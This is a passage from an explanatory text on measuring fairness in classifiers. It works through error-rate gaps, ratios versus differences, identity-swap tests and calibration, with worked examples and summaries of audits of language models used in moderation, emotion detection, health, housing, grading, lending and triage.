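*Accept or Deny?* (2025), which evaluates language models on loan decisions, defines equal opportunity as qualified applicants having the same chance of approval whatever their group. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) applies this definition to students who deserve a high score. Both papers compare true positive rates, while Atwood and colleagues compare false positive rates.

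The two versions differ mainly in which outcome is called "positive". If "positive" meant that a comment deserves to stay up, the true positive rate would be the share of harmless comments that stay up, which is one minus the FPR under the original labeling. For the toxicity filter in the running example, that is 95% for comments about group A and 85% for comments about group B. Under both versions, equal opportunity requires equal error rates among people who deserve the good outcome. It doesn't constrain the other error rate, and someone has to decide which outcome is the good one.

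The two errors usually fall on different people:

| Use | "Positive" means | Who bears a false positive | Who bears a false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Toxic | The author of a harmless comment | The people a toxic comment attacks |
| Emotion detection | Angry | A writer who wrongly seems hostile | A writer whose complaint goes unnoticed |
| Health prediction | Likely to die within a year | A survivor who gets needless alarm or treatment | A dying patient who gets no extra care |
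| Housing placement | Likely to reach permanent housing | A client who needed more help than staff expected | A client whom staff pass over as a poor prospect |
| Lending | Will repay | The lender, and a borrower who can't repay | An applicant who would have repaid |
| Grading | Deserves a high score | Students competing for the same places | The student |
| Hiring | Suitable for the job | The employer, and a better candidate | A suitable applicant |

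Some of these entries depend on how people use the prediction. If a housing charity gave extra help to clients with poor prospects, a client with a false negative would get help they didn't need.

### Ratios and differences

The filter's FPR is 5% for A and 15% for B, so the ratio is 3 and the difference is 10 percentage points. Suppose a second filter has FPRs of 1% and 4%. Its ratio is worse, at 4, but its difference is smaller, at 3 points. Out of 1,000 harmless comments about each group, the first filter removes 100 more about B than about A, and the second removes 30 more. The second filter also has a lower FPR for both groups, so ranking it below the first because of its ratio would be odd.

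Ratios are more useful than differences when errors are rare. A fraud detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of one group and 0.5% of another has a difference of only 0.4 percentage points, but if the groups are the same size, five of every six people it wrongly flags belong to the second group.

Ratios also depend on whether the auditor counts errors or correct decisions. The filter wrongly removes 15% of harmless comments about B and 5% of those about A, so the rate for B is three times as high. It correctly leaves up 85% and 95%, so the rate for B is only 11% lower. The difference is 10 percentage points in both cases. Publishing both rates takes only one more number than publishing a ratio or a difference, and it lets readers calculate either.

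### More than two groups or classes

Fifteen groups make 105 pairs, so auditors need a way to summarize the differences. The simplest summary is the largest gap, which is the highest group's rate minus the lowest. It reflects the worst-treated group, but it tends to grow as the auditor adds groups, even if the classifier treats them all alike, because the rates of small groups vary by chance. Auditors can also compare every group with one reference group, but then an unusual result for the reference group distorts every comparison.

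A third option is to measure each group's distance from the rate for everyone. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, did this for predictions with four possible answers. They treat each class c in turn as the positive one and calculate, for each group g,

d(c, g) = |TPR_c(g) − TPR_c|.

TPR_c(g) is the share of group g's members in class c that the model classifies correctly, and TPR_c is the same share for everyone. The reported figures are the mean and the largest deviation of TPR_c(g) from TPR_c.

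Averaging the groups' deviations from the overall rate can make a gap look small. Suppose that for one class the true positive rate is 80% for men and 60% for women, and that there are four times as many men. The overall rate is 76%, so men deviate by 4 points and women by 16. The mean deviation is 10 points, which is half the actual gap, as it always is with two groups.

A true positive rate also doesn't show which wrong class the model predicted. In the housing data, if a client reached permanent housing, predicting a shelter counts as the same miss as predicting the street, which is a worse mistake. Men and women could therefore have equal true positive rates even if the model wrongly predicted shelters for men and the street for women. Only the full confusion matrix for each group would show that difference.

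### Why equal AUC isn't enough

Some audits compare AUC between groups, which avoids choosing a threshold. But the decision each affected person receives depends on the threshold.

Suppose four harmless comments about A have toxicity scores of 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, and four toxic ones have scores of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. The comments about B have the same scores plus 0.2. Within each group, every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1 for both. But at a threshold of 0.5, the filter marks none of the harmless comments about A as toxic and two of the four about B, so the FPRs are 0% and 50%.

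Groups can also have equal FPRs at one threshold but unequal AUCs. A lower AUC for one group is still worth reporting because it means the classifier ranks that group's cases less well, and moving the threshold can't fix that.

### An early measurement on toxic comments

Atwood and colleagues made one of the first direct measurements of FPR gaps in a prompted classifier, testing Google's PaLM 2 S on about 21,600 comments from the Civil Comments test set. They report that the developers of Flan-T5, an earlier language model, had already published a toxicity classifier's performance by group on the same data. Atwood and colleagues divided each group's FPR by the FPR of "the corresponding majority". The table shows these ratios for the prompted classifier and for the regression trained on PaLM 2 S's activations, before they tried any repairs.

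| Comments about | Prompted | Activation-based |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Jewish people | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| Other religions | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| Hindus | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Buddhists | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| Transgender people | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Women | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Other genders | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Black people | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Asian people | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Latino people | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Other races or ethnicities | 0.91 | 0.44 |
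| Gay and lesbian people | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Other sexual orientations | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Bisexual people | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The reference for the religions is comments about Christians. The paper doesn't name the other references, but they are probably comments about men, white people and heterosexual people, since the full results have no rows for these groups. If so, the ratios of 1.89 for Muslims and 0.57 for other genders have different denominators, and the group with the higher ratio may not have the higher FPR.

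The prompted classifier had its highest false positive rates on comments about minority religions. For eight of the fifteen groups, its false positive rate was lower than for the reference group. The activation-based classifier's ratios of each group's false positive rate to the reference group's were further from 1 than the prompted classifier's for ten groups, though not always to the group's disadvantage. It flagged harmless comments about Asian people only about a third as often as harmless reference comments. A classifier that rarely flags comments about Asian people may also miss more of the abuse aimed at them, but the paper doesn't report the false negative rates needed to check this.

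The paper also reports only the ratios between FPRs, not the FPRs themselves. A ratio of 1.89 could mean 1.9% against 1% or 38% against 20%, which would have very different consequences for a platform.

A comment also counted as toxic if even one rater called it toxic. This probably lowered the FPRs, because it kept borderline comments out of the negatives. It could have raised or lowered the ratios, depending on which groups' comments divided the raters. The same rule decided group membership, so a comment counted as being about Muslims if even one rater thought it was. Mistaken group labels mix the groups and tend to shrink the gaps between them.

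The study covers one model, one English dataset and a few handwritten prompts, and its classifiers were less accurate than the methods originally published with the dataset. It is good evidence that a prompted classifier can have large FPR gaps between groups on real comments, but the gaps in current models are probably not the same size.

### Emotions in African American Vernacular English

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested whether emotion detectors make different mistakes on African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, such as using "be" for habitual actions. The researchers scored 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area for the density of AAVE features and had people label 875 of them for seven emotions. About half of the 875 had a high density, and the true labels for those came only from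 three African American annotators who speak AAVE. "Group" here refers to the tweet's dialect because the data don't include the author's race.

One study compared false positive rates for the four best detectors. SpanEmo and a RoBERTa model are older classifiers trained for the task, and the other two are GPT-4o mini and Latimer, a GPT-based model fine-tuned on more diverse texts.

| Detector | Overall FPR for anger | FPR on AAVE ÷ FPR on other tweets |
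|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 2.8 |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 |
| RoBERTa | 15% | 2.3 |
| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 |

SpanEmo ties for the lowest ratio but has the largest difference. It wrongly detected anger in 25% of the other tweets and 60% of the AAVE tweets, a gap of 35 points. GPT-4o mini has the highest ratio, but its overall FPR is 12%, so its difference is probably only about 12 points. A company that chose the detector with the lowest ratio could end up with the one that wrongly detects anger in the most AAVE tweets. Part of SpanEmo's problem may be the threshold, since Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present at any score of 0.05 or more. A higher threshold would lower both rates and could change the gap.

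GPT-4o mini also missed joy four times as often in AAVE tweets, although its overall miss rate was only 9%. Latimer missed it 3.5 times as often. A detector that found more of every emotion in AAVE would have missed joy less often, so oversensitivity can't explain both results. Averaging over the emotions hid nearly all of these differences, and these four detectors' mean precision and recall on AAVE tweets were within 3 points of their values on the whole sample.

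Different people labelled the two sets of tweets, so the gap could come from the labels. This seems unlikely for anger, because the AAVE speakers generally reported more emotion than the other annotators did, which should have reduced false positives on AAVE tweets. Disgust is the exception, because the other annotators saw more of it in AAVE tweets than the AAVE speakers did. Some of the FPR gap for disgust, a ratio of between 2.3 and 2.9 for every detector except SpanEmo, may depend on which group's labels are used. Another limitation is that about a quarter of the AAVE tweets had only one annotator.

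Swearing may explain more of the anger gap than grammar does. The density score includes some profane features, and the detectors' predictions correlated more strongly with those features than the AAVE speakers' labels did. In the unlabelled tweets, SpanEmo predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27), but there are no true labels to check this against, so some of that anger could be real.

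### Predicting health outcomes

In health, it matters which outcome is called positive. Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2025), in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B the hospital notes of 500 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of dying within a year was low or high. They treated low risk as the positive, so their equal opportunity measure compares how often the models rated survivors in each group as low risk. This share was lower for African American survivors than for white survivors, by 3.5 percentage points with GPT-4, 3.8 with Claude 3 and 4.2 with Llama 3. It was 4.5 to 5.9 points lower for women than for men.

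The measure leaves out patients who died after the model had rated them low risk, arguably the more dangerous error. But it is possible to estimate that gap from the other figures. Overall, GPT-4 predicted low risk 8.2 points less often for African American patients than for white patients. Zhou and colleagues chose the patients so that the outcomes were roughly balanced within each group. If exactly half of each group died, the overall gap is the average of the gap among survivors and the gap x among those who died:

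−8.2 = (−3.5 + x) / 2, so x = −12.9.

GPT-4's rate of missed deaths was therefore about 13 percentage points lower among African American patients than among white patients. The same calculation gives a gap of about 19 points for Claude 3 and 12 for Llama 3. African American survivors got more false alarms than white survivors, but that difference was smaller than the gap in missed deaths. These estimates are rough because the groups were only approximately balanced, but an audit of equal opportunity alone would not have detected the gap in missed deaths.

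Some of the other gaps are hard to take seriously. When predicting whether patients would return to hospital within 90 days, GPT-4 had a racial gap of 9.8 points, but its accuracy was only 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. When predicting from text messages whether patients would meet an exercise goal, GPT-4 and Claude 3 had true positive rates 15 points higher for African American than for Hispanic patients, but there were only 60 test cases. If about 15 patients in each group met their goal, one patient changes a group's rate by nearly 7 points.

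Llama 3 had no gap in error rates between groups on two tasks diagnosing people from conversations, because it diagnosed everyone with schizophrenia, including the healthy participants.

### Predicting housing from case notes

Lee and colleagues used the records of 471 clients of a homelessness charity. The models predicted the best housing each client would reach by 2021, on a four-level scale from the street to permanent supportive housing. The inputs included age range and previous placements, and sometimes a summary of the outreach workers' notes. Deviations are in percentage points, calculated for race and gender with the formula above.

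| Model | Accuracy | Mean deviation | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 17B, prompted | 33.1% | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 23.2% | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 7.1 | 20.9 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned, with summaries | 68.6% | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| The same, with a hint about the best predictor | 68.6% | 6.0 | 47.0 |
| Random forest (a standard statistical model) | 61.2% | 7.1 | 17.4 |

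The prompted models look fair mainly because they performed so poorly. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and these models tended to predict a shelter or transitional housing regardless of the client. Fine-tuning made the 70B model useful but widened the gaps between groups, with lower true positive rates for women in particular.

Lee and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that adding the summaries to the fine-tuned model reduced the disparities. They held out 15% of the clients for testing, or about 70 people, and the dataset has roughly four men for every woman. The test set would therefore include about 14 women across four levels of housing, so a true positive rate for women could depend on three or four people. One different prediction could account for most of the fall from 20.9 to 9.7 points. The jump to 47 points came from telling the model that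 a client's best placement before 2019 was the strongest predictor. That jump is large enough to be worrying, but it might also be due to the predictions for a couple of clients.

The true label is also a problem here, because it records the housing that clients got. If landlords turned someone away because of their race, a model that predicted the person would end up on the street counts as correct. Equal error rates would then show only that the model predicts housing outcomes equally well for every group, including outcomes caused by discrimination.

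### Newer moderation systems

Audits of newer moderation systems often report flag rates, the share of all texts about a group that a system flags. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrails (models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs) on sentences from the web. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. These rates are high partly because each sentence had already set off at least one filter for training data.

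A flag rate mixes the error rates with the base rate:

flag rate = base rate × (1 − FNR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

If the toxicity filter had an FPR of 5% for both groups, it would still flag 27.5% of the comments about B and 12.5% of those about A, because more of the comments about B are toxic. A similar difference in content may explain the most extreme result from Stranisci and colleagues. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, and a blocklist of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the same sentences. Most of these sentences probably had sexual content, so many of the flags may have been correct under Llama Guard's policy.

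Two annotators also reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have allowed 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. That suggests many false positives, although the sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. The figure combines all groups, so it can't show which group's harmless sentences the guardrails flagged most.

Even a true FPR gap can come from the choice of test cases. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM had an FPR of 10.4% on statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for other groups. But eight of its 13 false positives about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. These figures imply about 125 harmless statements about Black people, so the FPR would be a little over 4% without the reclaimed slurs. When the wording was the same for every group, the false positive gaps mostly disappeared.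 GLM treats similar sentences about different groups much alike, but a platform that used it would still remove posts in which Black users reclaim a slur.

In the same paper, the model MiniMax made a serious error at similar rates for every group. It misclassified 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Comparing groups would not reveal this error, which penalises people for arguing against hate speech.

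Chance and Chang found signs that classifiers make more false positives for some communities and more false negatives for others. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word especially often, which silences Black and LGBTQIA+ authors. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation gave near-zero hate scores to many derogatory uses of the b-word, which leaves abuse of women online. Chance and Chang mainly reported Cohen's κ and F1, which combines precision and recall. Neither measure separates false positives from false negatives, so it is hard to tell how large each problem is.

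### Grading, lending and hiring

Grading is one of the few uses with plenty of true labels. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test, with 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. Trained human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band, and the model's results matched those bands 78% of the time. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages.

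Comparing scores within a band follows the logic of equalized odds because it compares essays with the same true label. It is also necessary because the raters had put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, but only 17% of the Japanese speakers'. A scoring gap of this kind would tend to raise medium essays by European speakers into the high band and lower high essays by East Asian speakers into the medium band, so East Asian students would receive more of the false negatives.

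However, the bands are wide ("medium" covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5), and the public data don't include the raters' exact scores. Since German speakers did better overall, their medium essays may have been closer to the top of the band, in which case some of the gap reflects a real difference in essay quality. Gayed rules out the mix of essays used for fine-tuning as the cause, but that doesn't show whether the medium essays differed in quality.

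In lending, the true label for "will repay" exists only for people who got a loan, so an auditor can't count the false negatives, which are the rejected applicants who would have repaid. Using the bank's decision as the true label would treat any past discrimination as correct. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) instead compared versions of real mortgage applications that were financially identical but came from minority or white neighbourhoods. They found gaps in denial rates of up to 20.6 points, which is strong evidence of unequal treatment but doesn't give an error rate for either group.

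Error rates are similarly hard to measure in hiring. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that there is no large collection of résumés with a known correct ranking that models haven't already seen in training. An employer could track how well the people it hired perform, but not how well those it rejected would have performed. Most outside audits therefore compare selection rates rather than error rates.

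## Tests that change only the group named

A gap between two groups' error rates can come from the way a classifier treats the groups, or from differences between their test cases. Suppose the toxicity filter in the running example ignores which group a comment mentions, but often misjudges harmless comments that quote an insult in order to criticise it. It marks 27.5% of those as toxic, and 2.5% of other harmless comments. If quotations make up 10% of the harmless comments about A and 50% of those about B, the FPRs are

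A: 0.1 × 27.5% + 0.9 × 2.5% = 5%

B: 0.5 × 27.5% + 0.5 × 2.5% = 15%.

These rates match those in the original table, so the confusion matrices alone can't show whether the filter is reacting to group B or to quotations. Either way, it removes too many harmless comments about B, but the two causes would need different fixes.

An auditor can distinguish between these explanations with an identity-swap test. The auditor takes a text or a profile, changes only the group it names, and runs every version through the classifier. A consistent difference between the answers must come from the words that changed. If the auditor has a true label that holds for every version, they can calculate error rates. Otherwise, the test only measures how far the decision shifts.

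### HateCheck and excess error

HateCheck (2021) is a collection of 3,728 short English test cases for hate speech detectors. It covers 29 kinds of statement, including open expressions of disgust, abuse with altered spelling, and quotations that challenge hate speech. Most of the cases come from templates. For example, "I really can't stand [group] like you" produces seven cases with the same true label, one each for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

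Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used these templates to calculate each group's excess error. Let e(t, g) be 1 if the classifier gets template t wrong for group g, and 0 if it gets it right. With T templates and G groups, the excess error of group g is

Δ(g) = (1/T) × Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/(G − 1)) × Σ e(t, h) ],

where the inner sum runs over all the other groups h. Hateful templates give an excess FNR, and harmless templates give an excess FPR.

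Here is a small case with four hateful templates and three groups:

| Template | Women | Muslims | Immigrants | Excess for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed | Caught | Caught | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | Missed | Caught | Missed | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 3 | Caught | Missed | Caught | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| 4 | Caught | Caught | Caught | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The last column averages 0.25, so the excess FNR for women is 25 percentage points. Subtracting the other groups' average FNR (25%) from the FNR for women (50%) gives the same answer, as it always does when every template exists for every group. Using the same templates for every group makes the comparison fair, because no group gets harder statements than another.

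### Hate against women in four current models

Wang and Song ran the test in September 2026 on four models from Chinese developers. They used the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 not. They prompted each model for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates on all of HateCheck. The next column gives the share of hateful templates for which the verdict depended on the group, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

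| Model | Balanced accuracy | Verdict depends on group | Excess FNR for women | The same, with a definition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 | Not given |

All four models would pass an ordinary accuracy check, and the least accurate has the smallest gap. Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women. If all 32 came from the shared templates, its FNR was nearly 10% for women and about 1.5% on average for the other groups. A platform that used Hy4 to compare how much abuse different groups receive would undercount abuse of women. Hy4 also had an excess FNR of 2.9 points for immigrants, but no other group had a clear excess in any model.

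The models often gave different reasons for their verdicts on the same sentence when the group named changed. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of a specific individual, but it described the same sentence about trans people as aversion to a group. In 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song compared for Hy4, the reason given for the miss was that the statement was personal or did not target a group, while the reason given for at least one other group's version cited that group's protected status. The count was 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

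These reasons may not show how the models reached their verdicts. The requested format put the label before the reason, so the reason could be a justification added afterwards. Wang and Song also sorted the reasons with automatic word patterns, a fairly blunt method. But a moderator who reads such a reason would see hatred of women described as a private quarrel, however the model reached its verdict.

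One possible defence of the models is that identical wording doesn't guarantee identical meaning. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity, so a threat to murder "that woman" could more easily be a threat against one individual. This can't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general. The models also didn't usually label abuse non-hateful just because it was personal. All four models misclassified 26 of HateCheck's cases, and 24 of those were insults or threats that didn't target a protected group, such as "You are human garbage", which the models labelled hateful and HateCheck labels non-hateful.

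Hy4 probably got fewer than 32 separate statements wrong. Nine of its 32 misses were statements with altered spelling, and it tended to miss a statement and its respelled version together.

### Adding a definition

One possible remedy is to define hate speech in the prompt. Wang and Song did this with HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics. The excess FNR for women fell by 1.5 points for Hy4 and 1.8 for DeepSeek. Neither fall was statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a modest improvement. Both models still missed clearly more hate against women than against other groups.

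The definition had a larger effect on immigrants. It lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and adding it to the prompt raised Hy4's excess FNR for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 statements that it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition didn't list immigrants. These misses are hard to call simple mistakes, because HateCheck's labels protect immigrants and its definition arguably doesn't. A platform that puts its own policy in a prompt could create a similar gap by leaving a group off the list.

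### False positives with the wording held fixed

Most of the false positive gaps disappeared once the wording was the same for every group. On the shared templates, GLM still had an excess FPR of 3.6 points for Black people (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8), which is only three or four of the 96 harmless templates. With so few harmless templates, the test is more likely to miss a small false positive gap than a small false negative gap.

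### Comparison with 2021

Earlier models also had the gap for women. Wang and Song report that in 2021, BERT classifiers (smaller language models with extra training for this task) made errors about twice as often on HateCheck's examples of abuse aimed at women as on those aimed at other groups, and that a later test of GPT-3.5 found a similar gap. They conclude that the weakness is structural because it has persisted through large changes in how developers build and train models. But MiniMax's excess FNR for women was too small to distinguish from zero, which counts against their conclusion and indicates that the weakness is avoidable. This test included no American models, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is among them.

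### Shifts in decisions without a true label

Most decisions about people have no set of cases with known right answers. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured only how a model's answers changed with the person's age, gender and race. A language model wrote yes-or-no question templates for 70 decisions, from granting parole to approving a refund, in which "yes" was always the outcome the person wanted. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 questions.

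Tamkin and colleagues ran these tests on Claude 2.0, a model now many generations old, and rescaled the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as in the score described earlier. Their discrimination score is the average difference in log-odds between a group and a baseline, a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. With a threshold of 0.5, the increase from 95% to 98% would not change any decisions.

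Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. When names rather than explicit labels signalled race and gender, the effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller. The result for age is hard to interpret because the right answer sometimes depends on age. For example, one of the 70 decisions was whether to approve someone's enlistment, and the ages went up to 100.

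A lending decision should not change when only the applicant's race does. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on versions of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, each with one of three invented credit scores and an applicant described as Black or white. The model approved the Black versions 8.5 percentage points less often and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant to have the same chance of approval. For applicants with low scores, the approval gap grew to 13.3 percentage points.

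The gap varied greatly between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of the white versions and 42% of the Black ones, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 approved 87% of both. Llama 3 8B approved everyone. Claude 3 Opus answered 99.6% of the requests about white applicants but only 74.3% of those about Black applicants, after up to ten attempts, so its approval rates leave out many of the Black versions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) later signalled race through names and locations as well, and found gaps in the same direction across several generations of models.

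If race has no bearing on the right answer, then whenever a model approves one version and rejects the other, one of the two decisions must be wrong. But the test can't show which. Let π be the share of applicants who would repay, which is the same for both races because the applications are the same. With approval as the positive verdict,

approval gap = π × (gap in true positive rates) + (1 − π) × (gap in FPRs).

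If 90% of applicants would repay, a gap of 8.5 points could mean that, among those who would repay, the model approves Black applicants 9.4 points less often than white applicants, with no racial gap among those who would default. It could also mean that there is no gap among those who would repay and that, among those who would default, the model approves white applicants 85 points more often than Black applicants. Both explanations fit the result, though the first is far more plausible.

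### Choosing between two people

Some tests ask a model to choose between two people instead of judging one at a time. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, tested 20 models this way. Each model received pairs of documents, such as job evaluations or rental applications, with a man's name and gender on one and a woman's on the other. The model chose between them twice, with the names and genders swapped the second time.

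A model that based its choice only on the documents would choose the same document both times, and therefore one woman and one man. When being chosen was desirable, as with a promotion or a loan, the models chose women in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions. The share of pairs in which the woman was chosen both times was therefore about 13 percentage points higher than the share in which the man was. Removing the gender field but keeping the names reduced the women's share of decisions to 54.1%. When being chosen was undesirable, as with a layoff or an eviction, the models chose women 48.7% of the time. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny or absent.

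The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as gender. In the desirable scenarios, the models chose whoever came first 57.2% of the time. Since each gender came first once in every pair, this doesn't distort the average for gender, but it can hide a gender preference. A model that always chose the first candidate would choose women half the time and appear neutral.

The format of the question can also affect the results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons, while switching between rating and ranking had effects about as large as those of the names. Taken with the earlier studies, this suggests that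 the direction of bias depends on the model, the decision and the way of asking, so an auditor can't assume it in advance.

### Answers that change for no reason

A model can change its answer for reasons other than the group named. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models to rate the urgency of 9,346 emergency patients from 1 to 5, describing each patient once as a man and once as a woman, with a first name to match. DeepSeek V3.1 rated the two versions differently for 12.0% of the patients. But it also changed its rating for 9.9% of them when the patient was given a new first name of the same gender and race. When Young and Matthews deleted the name, age and gender, which should have made the two versions identical, its ratings still differed for 11.9%.

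The share of changed ratings is therefore almost useless as a measure of gender bias in this model, but the direction of the changes is more informative. With name and gender included, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man. With the personal details deleted, the ratio was 1.00. For chest pain, the ratio with name and gender included was 9.1 (91 changes against women and 10 against men).

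Nemotron 3 Super had the highest share of changed ratings of the five models, at 43.8%, but most of that instability probably has nothing to do with gender, because the model changed 63.5% of its ratings when the personal details were missing. Young and Matthews treated anything above 5% as more than random variation. To support this threshold, they sent identical cases to Gemini 3 Flash twice, and it changed only 0.4% of the ratings. That result clearly doesn't carry over to the other models. Auditors need to repeat identical inputs on every model they test, and ideally also swap names within a group.

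### Artificial sentences

Templates keep the wording fixed but make the tests less realistic. *GPT-HateCheck*, which uses language models to write more varied tests, criticises HateCheck's cases as generic and too simple in structure to match real data. Hy4's excess FNR of 8.3 points is an average over HateCheck's mix of statements. Real abuse of women contains a different mix, so the gap on a platform could be larger or smaller.

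Small changes to a template can also change the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the templates from earlier bias tests without changing their meaning. Across four tasks, the measured bias fell by as much as 81% or rose by as much as 162%. They tested older models, and some later results have been steadier. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, found that the effects they measured stayed similar when they rewrote their questions in a range of formats and styles.

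*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) similarly tested GPT-6 Luna, which had shown almost no social bias when rating places on traits such as their residents' intelligence. That result held when the prompt was reworded, so the model hadn't simply learned to give safe answers to one published prompt. But reversing the rating scale raised its refusal rate on one set of questions about intelligence from 10% to 61%, so an auditor who tried only the original wording would have badly underestimated how often the model refuses.

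### What else a name changes

Swapping a name may change more than the group it suggests. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked several models what its test names suggested. One model associated 93% of the Black-coded names with lower status, compared with 56% for people and none for Qwen. No model associated a white-coded name with lower status. Names can also suggest a region or a wave of immigration, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) notes in its audit of résumé screening. A model that prefers "Emily" to "Keisha" may therefore be responding to race, class or both.

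This is a serious problem for a study of why a model discriminates, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to use the model, because applicants with such names would lose out whatever the model was reacting to. Stating race outright avoids most of the ambiguity but is less realistic, since a lender would be unlikely to give a model the applicant's race. Using both methods, as Tamkin and colleagues did, at least shows whether the result depends on how race is signaled.

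### Passing the test with unequal error rates

The filter at the start of this section would pass an identity-swap test because it ignores the group named, but it would still remove 15% of the harmless comments about B and 5% of those about A. A classifier can pass the test and still have unequal error rates whenever groups differ in how they write or in what people write about them. For example, an emotion detector that wrongly labels tweets in African American Vernacular English as angry could give the same answer whichever name appears above the tweet. Rozado raises a similar concern about applications. Men and women may describe their achievements differently, and model-written documents with interchangeable labels would not capture that difference.

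A model can also fail a swap test while its overall rates look acceptable. DeepSeek V3.1 placed women and men in the two most urgent categories at rates 2.4 percentage points apart, within the 5-point limit that Young and Matthews set in advance. An audit that compared only those rates would have passed the model, even though it was about nine times as likely to downgrade a woman with chest pain as a man with the same symptoms.

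## Whether a score means the same in every group

Many people who use a classifier use its score as well as its label. A moderator may start with the comments a toxicity filter scores highest, and a lender may set an interest rate from a predicted chance of default. Both rely on a score of 0.6 meaning the same thing in every group.

A classifier satisfies group calibration if, within each group, cases with score r turn out positive a fraction r of the time. With S for the score,

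P(Y = 1 | S = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and every group g.

Researchers have proposed this as a fairness criterion since the 1960s, as Cruz and colleagues note.

Suppose the toxicity filter gives a score of 0.6 to 100 comments about A and 100 about B. Human raters judge 45 of the comments about A and 75 of those about B to be toxic, so the score is 15 percentage points too high for A and 15 too low for B. An auditor who pools the groups would miss this, because 120 of the 200 comments are toxic, which matches the score of 0.6. If the platform removes all 200 comments, it removes 55 harmless ones about A and 25 about B.

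A score can also be miscalibrated and still mean the same thing in both groups. If 45% of comments with a score of 0.6 were toxic in each group, the filter would overstate toxicity equally for A and B, and the same correction would work for both. The example above needs a different correction for each group.

A score can be calibrated in every group and still not be useful. If a filter gave every comment the base rate for its group, 0.1 for comments about A and 0.3 for comments about B, it would be perfectly calibrated in both groups but wouldn't separate toxic comments from harmless ones within either group. An audit should therefore report a measure of ranking, such as AUC, alongside calibration.

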